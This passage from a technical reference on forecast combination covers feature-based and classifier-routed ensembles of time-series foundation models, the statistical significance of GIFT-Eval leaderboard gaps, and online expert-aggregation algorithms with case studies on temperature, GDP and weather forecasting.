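A compromise is to use data from all the districts to learn which observable features of a series indicate which model will forecast it better. For example, if ARIMA does better where demand has a weak daily cycle, the utility can pool the errors from all 100 such districts. It can then estimate one weight from 500 errors, although these carry less information than 500 independent errors if the districts share the same weather.

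The features can point to the wrong model, however. The weights are then reversed to 0.29 and 0.71, and the squared error is 18.14. With these weights, the features have to be right in more than 75% of districts to beat equal weights. The utility can lower this threshold by using less extreme weights when the features are less reliable. If they are right in exactly 75% of districts, weights of 0.61 and 0.39 give a squared error of 15.01, slightly better than equal weights.

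### Learning weights from features

Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, developed the first large system of this kind, which came second in the M4 competition. The name stands for feature-based forecast model averaging. The procedure has two phases, of which the first takes four steps:

1. Collect many reference series and hold out the end of each one.
2. Fit every base model to the earlier part of each series and forecast the held-out part.
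3. Describe the earlier part by a set of features, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.
4. Train a second model, called a meta-model, that takes the features and gives a weight to each base model. The aim of the training is to minimise the average loss of the weighted forecasts over the reference series.

In the second phase, the forecaster computes the same features for a new series, obtains its weights from the meta-model and averages the base models' forecasts with them. This requires no validation window for the new series, which helps when its history is short. But if none of the reference series resembles the new one, the meta-model has no good basis for its weights.

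Training on forecast loss has an advantage over training a classifier to name the best model because it accounts for the size of each mistake. Suppose two models have losses of 1.00 and 1.01 on one series, and 1.00 and 2.00 on another. Choosing the worse model is one classification error on either series, but it adds 100 times as much forecast loss on the second.

Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (*Toto 2.0*, 2026) applied the FFORMA approach to ten foundation models, including five sizes of their own model, Toto 2.0. Their meta-model is a set of boosted trees. Its inputs include the average level and variability of the recent data, autocorrelation, seasonality, frequency and horizon, and a softmax turns its outputs into weights. They trained twenty versions, one for each combination of frequency and horizon class. In their report of 5 June 2026, the ensemble ranked first on every GIFT-Eval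 leaderboard measure, with a tie on one.

The weights are better evidence for the value of Chronos-2 in this pool than for that of the Toto family. Chronos-2 received 32% of the total weight, more than three times the 10% it would get if all ten models were weighted equally. Khwaja and colleagues emphasise that the five Toto models together received more, at 39%, but equal weights would have given them 50%.

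Khwaja and colleagues score each model separately on each window by dividing its MASE and CRPS by those of the seasonal naive forecast and averaging the two ratios. A meta-model that minimises a weighted average of such scores doesn't account for errors that cancel when forecasts are combined. If two models forecast 98 and 104 and the outcome is 101, each misses by 3. The weighted average of their absolute errors is therefore 3 whatever the weights, even though the equal-weight forecast is 101.

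### One model when confident, an average otherwise

The GIFT-Eval leaderboard has become the main place to compare such systems. The organisers calculate its headline accuracy score by dividing a method's MASE on each of the 97 tasks by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE, then taking the geometric mean of these ratios. A score of 0.70 means roughly 30% less error than the seasonal naive forecast.

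*TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that chooses between selection and averaging for each series. Its pool has four foundation models: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. For each series, the system computes 305 features that describe the series' history, each model's accuracy on the most recent part of that history, and each model's current forecast.

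Four classifiers, one per model, then estimate how likely each model is to be the best. Ning and colleagues trained them on about 155,000 examples from the benchmark's training data. The system scales the four outputs to sum to one and uses two numbers to decide what to do:

- The margin is the difference between the two highest outputs.
- The diversity is the standard deviation of the four forecasts at each step, relative to the scale of the series and averaged over the horizon.

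If the margin is below 0.12 or the diversity is below 0.02, the system averages all four forecasts, with weights inversely proportional to each model's MASE on one validation window. Otherwise it uses only the model with the highest output. For example, with outputs of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the margin is 0.10, so the system averages the forecasts. Ning and colleagues chose the two thresholds by testing 80 combinations on training tasks held out from classifier training.

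The table gives some of the scores that Ning and colleagues reported in June 2026. TSOrchestra and MoiraiAgent use a language model to combine or choose foundation models, and ZooCast matches each series to suitable models by similarity. Synapse and TimeCopilot are discussed below.

| System | Type | Relative MASE | Difference from Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeRouter | selection or average | 0.6765 | −3.1% |
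| TSOrchestra | language model and ensemble | 0.6768 | −3.0% |
| MoiraiAgent | language model selects | 0.6887 | −1.3% |
| ZooCast | similarity-based choice | 0.6920 | −0.8% |
| Chronos-2 | single model | 0.6978 | 0 |
| Synapse | changing weights | 0.6986 | +0.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | single model | 0.7050 | +1.0% |
| TimeCopilot | median of three models | 0.7051 | +1.0% |
| PatchTST-FM | single model | 0.7069 | +1.3% |
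| Sundial | single model | 0.7502 | +7.5% |

Ning and colleagues describe 0.6765 as a new best score, but their comparison leaves out the Toto 2.0 ensemble, which also took first place that month.

The TimeRouter paper also reports results for a version that always uses the classifiers' first choice. Compared with that version, falling back on the average lowered the overall score by 0.0013, a small part of the 0.0213 improvement over Chronos-2. It lowered the score by 0.0090 on long horizons and 0.0014 on medium ones, but raised it by 0.0014 on short ones. Most of TimeRouter's advantage over the best single model therefore comes from choosing models well, and averaging matters mainly for long forecasts.

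The choice of models in the pool affects the score more than the choice of fallback. Removing Chronos-2 hurts most, raising the score to 0.6876. In pools of two, however, the best partner for Chronos-2 was Sundial, the least accurate of the four models by itself. That pair scored 0.6847, compared with 0.6863 for Chronos-2 with the much stronger PatchTST-FM. The gap is small, but it fits the earlier point that a weaker model can be a useful partner if it errs in different places.

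### Which gaps on the leaderboard mean anything

Small differences between scores could easily come from the particular tasks in the benchmark. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, estimated this uncertainty for their own model, PatchTST-FM, and three strong competitors. They drew 10,000 random resamples of the tasks and recalculated the ratio between two models' scores each time. Tasks that use the same dataset at the same frequency are not independent, so they resampled those tasks together, as 55 groups instead of 97 tasks.

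| Comparison on GIFT-Eval | MASE ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST-FM / Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987 to 1.041 |
| PatchTST-FM / TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 | 0.977 to 1.032 |
| PatchTST-FM / Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982 to 1.062 |

All three intervals include 1, so the benchmark can't show which model in each pair is better. For independently developed models like these, a gap must be about 3% or 4% to clearly exceed the noise.

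A smaller gap is enough to tell two systems apart when their forecasts are similar, because they tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. On TIME, another benchmark, Wen and colleagues compared two versions of their own model that differed only in training data. The ratio was 0.986, with an interval from 0.975 to 0.995, so a gap of 1.4% was enough to distinguish them.

TimeRouter often uses Chronos-2's forecast, so its 3.1% lead over that model is probably real. Its 0.04% lead over TSOrchestra is almost certainly meaningless, since replacing TimeRouter's classifiers with LightGBM, another standard type, changed the score by just as much. The 1.0% gap between Chronos-2 and TimeCopilot's median is also too small to show that the median is worse.

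The intervals don't show how much a score would change if the developers retrained the model, and they don't correct for the luck that helps an entry rank first on a leaderboard of more than a hundred.

The same analysis supports choosing a model for each task. Wen and colleagues ranked 14 models on every task. Chronos-2 had a median MASE rank of 3 but came last on at least one task. Each of the four models they examined in detail came first on some tasks and near the bottom on others. Part of this variation is noise, which no selection method can exploit.

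### Choosing for each dataset and horizon

Thierry and Rochet choose a strategy once for each of the 97 tasks instead of once for each series, so each choice rests on roughly 100 to 600 validation windows. They store the choices in a fixed table, which leaves almost nothing to decide at forecast time.

Their general selection procedure did worse than the best single model, a fine-tuned version of Toto 2.0, when it was used for every task. The full system replaces the procedure with specialised models and hand-built blends wherever these did better in validation. Its mean MASE rank was 19.4, against 38.0 for the general procedure, and this put the full system third of 130 entries on 14 September 2026.

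| How the full system forecasts | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| One specialised model | 16 |
| Blend with at least one specialised model | 32 |
| Blend of general models only | 22 |
| General selection procedure | 27 |

Every blend in the table gives its two to four members equal weights. Thierry and Rochet cite the forecast combination puzzle as the reason, and they use their validation data to choose the members rather than to estimate weights. This resembles the subset averaging that Elliott and Liao proposed for survey forecasts.

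The general procedure had a mean rank of 19.8 on the 27 tasks where the full system kept it, compared with 28.1 for the best single model. On the other 70 tasks, the published averages imply a mean rank of about 45 for the general procedure and 19 for the full system. Thierry and Rochet made these assignments from validation data, so the comparison does not rely on hindsight. Selection by past scores can therefore work well for part of a collection and poorly for the rest.

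Ranks make the improvement look larger than it is. Moving from 45th to 19th place on those 70 tasks took only the 2.0% median reduction in MASE mentioned earlier, because so many entries have nearly the same accuracy. Part of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, since 48 tasks use at least one specialised model, and the results do not show how much equal-weight blending contributed on its own.

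The system can still change its choice for an individual forecast under strict conditions. For tasks assigned to the general procedure, it tests the chosen model on two segments of the recent history. It switches only if the model's error is high and a challenger is at least 10% better on average, better on both segments and better on CRPS. It also keeps the chosen model when recent activity differs from activity in those segments, as happens with hourly solar data at dawn and dusk. Thierry and Rochet found that recent accuracy was misleading at those times. Validation windows from the wrong hours may have caused a similar problem for the stackers in Bosch and colleagues' solar example.

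### Changing the weights within a forecast

*Synapse* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights at every step of the horizon. The paper motivates this with an "oracle", a hypothetical forecaster who knows the outcomes and uses the best of several foundation models at each step. On GIFT-Eval, the oracle changed models at about half of the steps in transport and web data.

Chance would also produce the frequent switching that Das and colleagues take as proof that a fixed choice is insufficient. If six models were equally good and their errors were independent at every step, the oracle would switch 83% of the time, although nobody could predict the switches. Chance also lowers the oracle's error, because the smallest of six random errors is lower than their average. The oracle therefore shows how much a perfect chooser could gain, but not how much of that gain is predictable.

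Synapse itself starts with weights inversely proportional to each model's recent CRPS. It then works through the horizon as follows:

1. Draw random values from each model's forecast distribution for the next step, with more draws from models with larger weights.
2. Pool the draws and read the combined quantiles from them. This amounts to a weighted average of distributions.
3. Treat the median of the combined forecast as if it were the actual outcome.
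4. Score every model against that invented outcome, drop the oldest entry from the record of scores, and recompute the weights for the next step.

Synapse receives no real observations after the forecast origin. Once the horizon is longer than the scoring window, the weights depend entirely on how closely each model agrees with Synapse's own earlier forecasts. Models near the combined median gain weight and pull later medians towards themselves. Like a median, this offers some protection against one faulty model. But if only one model correctly forecasts a fall in demand, Synapse reduces that model's weight as the fall begins.

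Das and colleagues report that updating the weights clearly beat keeping them fixed. The leaderboard evidence is mixed. In the June 2026 comparison, Synapse was level with Chronos-2 alone. On 14 September 2026, the entry with the best mean MASE rank, 14.9, combined Synapse with STRIDE, a method that uses a language model's reasoning to improve a foundation model. That result does not show how much each method contributed.

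### Letting a language model choose

Several recent systems let a language model make the choice. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) describes one that analyses a series, proposes models, compares them by cross-validation and explains its choice. Its GIFT-Eval entry, however, took the median forecast of three foundation models (Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex). The entry therefore tests the median rather than the language model's ability to choose.

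TimeSeriesScientist, which Zhao and colleagues released in October 2025, has a language model choose among exactly the three strategies compared throughout this reference. The system first proposes candidates from a library of 21 models, tunes them and keeps the few with the lowest validation MAPE. Its published guidelines then recommend:

- single-best selection if the leading model's validation score is at least 5% better than the second's
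- performance-weighted averaging with limits on the weights and some shrinkage
- a median or trimmed mean if the forecasts "disagree substantially"

These conditions are sensible, but the formulas do not implement them well. The first problem is the validation score, which is the average of a model's MAE and MAPE after min–max normalisation. This rescaling sets the best model's value to 0 and the worst model's to 1 on each measure, so a model that is best on both measures has a score of 0.

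The lead is the difference between the two best scores divided by the best score:

$$\text{lead}=\frac{s_{(2)}-s_{(1)}}{s_{(1)}}$$

When the best score is zero, the lead is undefined. If the software avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant, the lead becomes enormous, and the 5% condition holds however close the models are. Suppose three models have MAEs of 4.00, 4.02 and 4.10, with MAPEs in the same proportions. The first is only 0.5% better than the second, but its lead would be undefined or enormous.

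Even when no model is best on both measures, the rescaling can exaggerate a lead. If the three MAPEs were instead 5.1%, 5.0% and 5.4%, the first two models would have scores of 0.125 and 0.100. The second would lead by 25%, even though it is 2% better on MAPE and 0.5% worse on MAE.

The weights begin as inverse-loss weights on these rescaled scores, with a constant of only 0.00000001 added. As in the earlier example of rescaled losses, a model with a score of zero gets practically all the weight. The next step limits each weight to between 0.02 and 0.80, and the last takes 90% of the result and adds 10% of equal weights. With three models, this gives

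$$w_{\text{best}}=0.9\times 0.80+\frac{0.1}{3}=0.753,\qquad w_{\text{other}}=0.9\times 0.02+\frac{0.1}{3}=0.051$$

These weights sum to 0.856, although Zhao and colleagues require weights that sum to one. For the utility's three models, with past errors of 4, 5 and 10 megawatts and forecasts of 100, 104 and 126, the combined forecast would be 87. That is lower than any of the three forecasts, purely because the weights sum to less than one.

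Dividing by 0.856 gives a proper average of 101.8 megawatts but raises the best model's weight to 88%, above the supposed limit of 80%. The three models with almost identical MAEs would also get weights of 88%, 6% and 6%, although inverse-loss weights based on their actual errors would each be close to one third.

A better method would divide each error measure by its average over the candidates, which removes the units but keeps the ratios between models. The utility's weights would then be 44%, 36% and 20% after shrinkage, and the forecast would be 106.6. None of the weights would reach a limit, so they would sum to one without further correction.

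The published formulas have two smaller flaws. One of two supposedly equal expressions for the weights has a reversed sign and would give the most weight to the least accurate model. The trimmed mean also equals the simple average in pools of fewer than five models, because Zhao and colleagues restrict the trimmed fraction to less than 25% at each end. In a pool of three, only the median offers any protection from an extreme forecast.

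The software may handle some of these cases differently from the paper. In the README for the public code, Zhao and colleagues list the simple average, weighted average, median and trimmed mean as ensemble methods, but not single-best selection. Their example settings use three models, and one example sets the method to a weighted average. The README does not describe how the code calculates the weights.

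The published tests don't show whether the language model chooses well. Zhao and colleagues report 10.4% less error on average than statistical methods and 38.2% less than general language models that forecast directly. When they removed one part of the system at a time, the error rose by about 42% without data cleaning, 28% without data analysis and 36% without model tuning. None of these experiments changed the combination rule. A useful test would keep the same three models and compare the language model's choice with equal weights and with always using the median.

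The validation scores are also doubtful for the longest forecasts. The experiments used 512 observations to forecast up to 720 steps ahead, so the history was too short for a full-length validation window.

### What to do when forecasts disagree

TimeRouter and TimeSeriesScientist handle disagreement between forecasts in opposite ways. TimeRouter averages the forecasts when they agree, and selects a single model only if they disagree and the classifiers are confident. TimeSeriesScientist uses a median or trimmed mean when the forecasts disagree.

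A simple case shows when picking one forecast is better than averaging. Suppose two forecasts are d megawatts apart and the outcome will equal one of them. A forecaster who picks the right one with probability p has an expected squared error of (1 − p)d², while the average of the two always has a squared error of d²/4. Picking is therefore better if p is above 75%. With absolute error, picking has an expected error of (1 − p)d and averaging has an error of d/2, so p only has to be above 50%.

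The distance d does not affect either threshold. The choice of strategy matters more when the forecasts disagree more, but the better choice depends on how reliably the forecaster can tell which model is right. TimeRouter averages the forecasts when they nearly agree, which is harmless but can't gain much because the choice makes little difference in those cases.

This casts doubt on Ning and colleagues' explanation for why averaging helps on long horizons. They argue that disagreement between models is more informative there, but their rule makes averaging less likely when models disagree more. A more plausible explanation is that the classifiers are less certain about long horizons, so the margin between the top two models is more often too small to select one.

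The two systems also differ in how much evidence they have. TimeRouter's classifiers learned from about 155,000 examples, so a confident choice may be right often enough to justify using one model. TimeSeriesScientist has only the validation scores of a few models on one series. With so little evidence, taking the median is reasonable when the forecasts disagree, especially if one is far from the rest. It is riskier if the forecasts form two groups, since the median falls within the larger one.

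## Updating weights as the data drift

When drift changes which model is best, weights based on old errors favor the wrong one.

Suppose two unbiased models have independent errors, with mean squared errors of 1 and 4. Weights inversely proportional to mean squared error are then 0.8 and 0.2. At some date, the first model's mean squared error changes to 4 and the second's to 1.

| Rule | MSE before the swap | MSE after, old weights | MSE after, corrected weights |
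|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-error weights | 0.80 | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| Single best model | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the inverse-error weights are out of date for a share p of the time, their average squared error is 0.80 + 1.80p. This is higher than the error of equal weights once p exceeds 25%. Single-best selection also has a higher error than equal weights if it uses the wrong model more than 8% of the time. The median of two forecasts is their average, so robust aggregation gives the same results as equal weights here. In larger pools, the median still has no weights to go out of date.

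### Rolling windows and discounted errors

The simplest way to keep weights current is to compute them from only the latest n errors. After the swap, old errors gradually leave this rolling window. If a share f of the window still comes from before the swap, the inverse-error weights have a squared error of about

$$0.80+1.80f^2$$

This equals 1.25 when f is one half, so the weights match equal weights after about n/2 new errors. Without a rolling window, it would take 200 new errors to offset 200 from before the swap.

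Shorter windows adapt faster but give noisier weights. With normally distributed errors, the noise adds roughly 0.51/n to the squared error in this example. The last column of the table shows the total extra squared error, compared with correct weights, until the window contains no old errors.

| Window n | Extra MSE from noise | New errors needed to match equal weights | Total extra squared error after a swap |
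|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 10 | 13 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 25 | 31 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 50 | 61 |

A window of 100 does better than a window of 20 by about 0.02 per period but worse by 48 at every swap, so it is better overall only if swaps are more than about 2,300 periods apart.

Short windows do well here because the two models differ so much in accuracy. If their mean squared errors were 1 and 1.2, the best weights would improve on equal weights by less than 1%, and noise in the estimated weights would cancel that gain in any window shorter than about 120 errors. If the models then swapped accuracies, a window that long would need 60 new errors just to return to equal weights, so equal weights would be hard to improve on.

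Discounting is a smoother way to forget. The forecaster updates each model's average squared error $v_i$ with its latest error $e_{i,t}$:

$$v_{i,t}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{i,t-1}+\alpha\,e_{i,t}^2$$

With α = 0.05, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a rolling window of 39 errors, but the weights match equal weights after 14 new errors instead of 20. However, old errors never disappear completely, and they still make up 14% of the estimate after 39 periods, when the rolling window would contain none.

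The US National Weather Service uses this kind of discounting in its National Blend of Models. The system first subtracts each model's recent bias and then weights the models by their discounted errors, according to *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026). The system sets α to 0.025 from September to May and to 0.05 in summer.

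Regression weights can adapt in similar ways. Diebold and Pauly (1987), in *Structural change and the combination of forecasts*, proposed giving recent observations more influence in the regression or letting its coefficients change over time. Aiolfi and Timmermann (2006), in *Persistence in forecasting performance and conditional combination strategies*, found that the best and worst models for economic series in the G7 countries tended to remain the best and worst. They sorted models into groups by past performance, averaged the forecasts within each group, estimated a weight for each group and shrank the weights towards equality. A shorter window becomes practical when there are only a few weights to estimate.

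### Errors that arrive late

Long horizons add a delay that changing the window cannot remove, because the newest h-step error known at date t comes from the forecast made at date t − h.

Suppose the swap affects outcomes from day 1 onwards and the window holds 20 errors. At a one-day horizon, the weights become equal in the forecast for day 11. At a 28-day horizon, forecasts for the first 28 days use only old errors, and the weights do not become equal until the forecast for day 38. The errors of overlapping 28-day forecasts are also correlated, so a window of 20 contains less information than 20 independent errors would.

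A forecaster could update the weights for 28-day forecasts using errors from one-day forecasts, which arrive much sooner. This works only if the same models do well at both horizons.

### Exponentially weighted averaging

Online learning is a branch of machine learning that studies rules which update after every outcome. Its researchers call the base models experts. Their standard algorithm is exponentially weighted averaging, also called Hedge:

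1. Give all k models equal weights.
2. Issue the weighted average of their forecasts.
3. When the outcome arrives, compute the loss $\ell_{i,t}$ of each model.
4. Multiply each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$, rescale the weights to sum to one, and return to step 2.

These are the exponential weights described earlier, except that the learning rate η replaces one over the temperature and each model's total loss replaces its average loss. At very high learning rates, the algorithm becomes "follow the leader", which is single-best selection repeated every period. Because the weights depend on total loss, even a small difference in average loss eventually makes them very unequal.

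In the swap example, with η = 0.1 and 100 periods before the swap, the first model's total loss is about 300 lower than the second's, so it gets nearly all the weight. The combination's squared error is then about 1.00, the same as the better model's, although weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.80. After the swap, the two models' total losses take another 100 periods to become equal.

The "gradient trick" addresses the first problem by scoring each model on whether more weight for it would have improved the combination. For squared error, it replaces the model's loss with

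$$2(\hat y_t-y_t)\,\hat y_{i,t}$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the combined forecast. Suppose the utility's three models forecast 100, 104 and 126, the combination is 106, and demand turns out to be 103. Exponential smoothing was the most accurate, with its forecast of 104. But ARIMA, at 100, gains the most weight because the combination was too high and ARIMA's forecast was the lowest. The algorithm can thus take account of errors that cancel, without estimating a covariance matrix.

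### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of a benchmark known only in hindsight. If no loss exceeds M, exponentially weighted averaging has a regret against the best single model of at most

$$\frac{\ln k}{\eta}+\frac{\eta M^2T}{8}$$

after T periods. With the best choice of η, this becomes $M\sqrt{(T/2)\ln k}$. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen to make the algorithm do badly. The bound on the average regret per period falls towards zero as T grows. For eleven models and a year of daily forecasts, it is about 6% of M per forecast, which is large if typical losses are far below the maximum. The best η also depends on T and M, which the forecaster may not know, so several newer algorithms set their learning rates from the data.

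An algorithm can have low regret and still have high error, because the best single model it is compared with may itself be poor. If the swap comes exactly halfway through the record, each model has an average squared error of 2.50, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. An algorithm that matched the best single model would then have no regret but twice the squared error of the simple average.

With the gradient trick, the benchmark is the best fixed mixture of models. Equal weights are one such mixture, so the algorithm can't do much worse than equal weights in the long run. In the swap example, however, equal weights are the best fixed mixture, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement on them.

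### Switching between models

The fixed-share algorithm, which Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, targets the best sequence of models instead. It adds one step to exponentially weighted averaging. After each update, it takes a small share σ of the total weight and divides it equally among all k models:

$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\sigma)\,\bar w_{i,t}+\frac{\sigma}{k}$$

where $\bar w_{i,t}$ is the weight after the exponential update. No weight can then fall below σ/k, so a model that was poor for years can recover quickly. In the swap example, with η = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the newly better model gets more than half the weight after about 12 periods instead of 100. (This calculation uses average losses, and actual losses would make the timing vary.)

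*Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) summarises bounds on the regret against the best sequence of models with at most m switches. The regret is of order $\sqrt{Tm\ln(kT)}$ for bounded losses. For "mixable" losses, which include squared error on a bounded range, a suitable algorithm has a regret of order m ln(kT). In both cases, the bound on the average regret no longer falls towards zero if the best model changes every few periods, because m then grows in proportion to T.

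### Bernstein online aggregation

Bernstein online aggregation (BOA), which Wintenberger introduced in 2017, gives each model its own learning rate. After each outcome it takes four steps:

1. Compute the model's excess loss $d_{i,t}$, which is its loss minus the weighted average loss of all the models.
2. Add $2.2\,d_{i,t}^2$ to a running total $V_{i,t}$, and set the learning rate $\eta_{i,t}$ to $1/\sqrt{V_{i,t}}$.
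3. Add $d_{i,t}+\eta_{i,t}d_{i,t}^2$ to the model's cumulative score $S_{i,t}$.
4. Make the next weight proportional to $\eta_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta_{i,t}S_{i,t}}$, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

The squared term in the third step penalises models with erratic losses. The forecaster does not need to know T or the largest possible loss. BOA's regret against a given model grows roughly with the square root of that model's summed squared excess losses, so the guarantee is stronger when the models' losses stay close together. But the learning rates can only fall, so the weights react slowly after a long record.

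### Temperature forecasts in France

Pfitzner and colleagues tested these algorithms on temperature forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The pool had eleven members: three raw weather models, three versions of the same models corrected by machine learning, and five quantiles from a set of simulations. Each combination of station and lead time had its own weights.

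A follow-up paper, *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2026), added rules for using some members only in certain conditions. The table gives the main results of the two studies.

| Method | RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.41 |
| Best single member in hindsight | 1.37 |
| Method of the US National Blend of Models | 1.31 |
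| Exponentially weighted averaging | 1.27 |
| BOA | 1.26 |
| Exponentially weighted averaging with the gradient trick | 1.25 |
| BOA with the gradient trick | 1.24 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 |
| BOA with conditional members | 1.21 |

BOA with the gradient trick had 12% less error than equal weights, and the difference was statistically significant for 99.7% of the combinations of station and lead time. Equal weights were a weak benchmark, though, because they gave the raw models as much weight as the much more accurate corrected ones. Correction reduced one raw model's RMSE from 2.27°C to 1.57°C.

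The bounds did not predict which algorithm would do best. Without the gradient trick, exponentially weighted averaging beat two newer algorithms with more refined bounds. One of these, MLpol, did slightly worse than the best single member, though it tied with BOA when the trick was used. Pfitzner and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to test several algorithms on their own data.

Errors fell as the rolling window grew, with a large improvement at about 360 days, when the window first included the same season a year earlier. Much of the drift was probably seasonal, so old errors became relevant again. But even a 60-day window, the length the French weather service uses in its forecasts, beat equal weights and the best single member.

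The long memory was a problem at Chamonix, in the Alps, in December 2021. For about ten days, every member except the two lowest quantiles forecast temperatures that were far too high. The algorithms had reduced the weights of these two quantiles almost to zero because they are too cold on most days by design. Even with a 500-day window, ten days of good forecasts were too few to offset hundreds of days of bad ones.

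### Models for certain conditions

The follow-up study uses sleeping experts, a term from online learning for ensemble members that take part only in certain conditions. The two low quantiles are for days when the combination would otherwise be too warm, and the two high quantiles are for days when it would be too cold. The other seven members always take part.

Boosted trees predict the error BOA would make without the four specialists. Their inputs include the spread of the forecasts and the errors at the first lead time, which forecasters already know when they issue forecasts for later lead times. The two low quantiles join the combination if the trees predict that BOA would be at least 0.5°C too warm, and the two high quantiles join if at least 0.5°C too cold.

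When a specialist is inactive, the algorithm scores it as if it had made the same forecast as the combination, so its record relative to the combination's doesn't change. Without this rule, a forecast meant for cold days would lose weight on ordinary days, when it shouldn't be used.

The specialists reduced the RMSE from 1.24°C to 1.21°C, slightly below that of the best fixed mixture in hindsight. The gain was significant for 36% of the combinations of station and lead time. It was larger in difficult cases:

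- For 48-hour forecasts at Chamonix, the RMSE fell from 1.68°C to 1.54°C.
- For November and December temperatures within one degree of freezing, when rain can turn to snow, it fell from 1.45°C to 1.29°C.

At four stations in southern France, large errors did not generally shrink. Pfitzner and colleagues also chose the 0.5°C threshold and the tree settings using data from September 2023 to February 2025, after the test period. A forecaster working at the time would not have had these data, although choosing a few settings for all stations probably gave only a small advantage.

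Fixed share reacted faster but made the forecasts noisier. It is better suited to lasting changes than to cold spells in which a normally poor forecast is right for a few days.

### A thousand networks for US output

Ballarin and colleagues compared simple, rolling and online weights on one-quarter-ahead forecasts of US GDP growth over 48 quarters. Each pool contained 1,000 neural networks, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout the test, so only the weights could adapt. The table shows mean squared errors relative to a constant forecast of average past growth. The third column uses a different network design from the first two.

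| Rule | Networks with the same settings | Networks with varied settings | Different design, varied penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.737 | 0.967 | 0.793 |
| Equal weights | 0.730 | 0.832 | 0.741 |
| Rolling inverse-error weights | 0.727 | 0.802 | 0.713 |
| Exponential weights, constant rate | 0.688 | 0.630 | 0.629 |
| AdaHedge | 0.590 | 0.484 | 0.588 |
| Follow the leader | 0.587 | 0.465 | 0.907 |

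AdaHedge is a form of exponential weighting that starts with a very high learning rate and lowers it as the losses show that following the leader works poorly. It beat equal weights in all 16 combinations of network design and pool that Ballarin and colleagues tested. Follow the leader beat equal weights by a larger margin than AdaHedge did in some combinations, but lost to equal weights in two.

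Rolling inverse-error weights improved on equal weights by only 0.1% to 4.6%. As in the earlier example of a large pool, the many mediocre models kept most of the total weight. In the pools with varied penalties, about a fifth of the networks were very poor because their penalty was so strong that their forecasts were close to zero. Removing these networks in advance would probably have made equal weights a stronger benchmark.

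The large gains rest on only 48 outcomes, which all 16 tests share, and squared error lets a few unusual quarters dominate the results. The theory does not settle the matter either. Ballarin and colleagues prove that the expected regret of follow the leader stays below a fixed limit however long the record, but they assume that the models' average losses do not change and that one model is truly best. For independent losses scaled between 0 and 1, one form of the limit is

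$$2+\frac{2\ln k+4}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the gap in average loss between the two best models. With 1,000 models, Δ would have to exceed 0.62 for this limit to fall below 48, the largest regret possible in 48 quarters. Among 1,000 similar networks, the two best will be much closer than that.

### Weather models over India

Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, combined five probabilistic weather models over India. They trained a neural network on forecasts from 2019 to 2022 to weight the models at each location, then tested it on temperatures in 2024 and 2025. They also developed an online algorithm, VT-MOS, that weights whole mixtures of models. It draws 1,000 random mixtures at the start, keeps a running loss for each, and combines them, favoring those with low losses.

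The average CRPS was 0.699 for equal weights, 0.583 for the best single model, 0.541 for the trained network and 0.515 for VT-MOS. Running VT-MOS with the network as a sixth model lowered the average to 0.503. Past data and online updating therefore each seem to help, although the network had little training data for one model, whose forecasts started in 2022. Equal weights were again a weak benchmark, since three of the five models scored above 1.

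The results for a simpler exponential algorithm, due to Vovk, are hard to reconcile. It scored 0.537 for India as a whole, much better than equal weights, but did worse than equal weights in all ten cities listed. In Delhi it scored 1.055, compared with 0.885 for equal weights.

Dhanuka and colleagues prove that the regret of VT-MOS against the best fixed mixture grows only with the logarithm of T. If temperatures at one place stay within a 40-degree range, the part of the bound that grows with T is about 527 degrees over two years of daily forecasts, or 0.72 per forecast. That is more than the method's average loss, so the bound is little help in judging accuracy over two years. They also measured regret against the best mixture in one region, which they chose because the hybrid beat the trained network by the most there, so the hybrid's advantage is likely to be smaller elsewhere.

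### Recurring and new drift

Rolling windows treat recent errors as the most relevant, but for a Saturday forecast, the previous weekend's errors may be a better guide than Friday's. Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*, distinguish recurring drift, in which old patterns return, from emergent drift, in which new ones appear, and their system, DynaME, handles the two differently.

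To handle recurring drift, DynaME finds the strongest cycles in recent history and fits a small regression for each. The regression for a weekly cycle, for example, learns from the values that followed the same point in each of the previous three weeks. A neural network then weights these regressions and a general model according to the current data.

For emergent drift, the system compares its latest known error with a running average of past errors. If the two differ sharply, it moves most of the weight to the general model, because the specialists have no examples of the new pattern. The formula squares the difference, so an unusually low error also triggers this fallback.

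Hong and colleagues tested DynaME on five datasets with three neural forecasting models and three horizons. It had a lower mean squared error than four other updating methods in 44 of the 45 cases. In a separate test with one of the forecasting models, they changed parts of the system:

| Version | Transformer temperature, hourly | Traffic | Electricity use | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the members | 3.001 | 0.407 | 4.962 | 1.005 |
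| Learned weights that ignore the current data | 2.556 | 0.386 | 4.327 | 0.906 |
| Full system | 1.676 | 0.376 | 4.073 | 0.845 |

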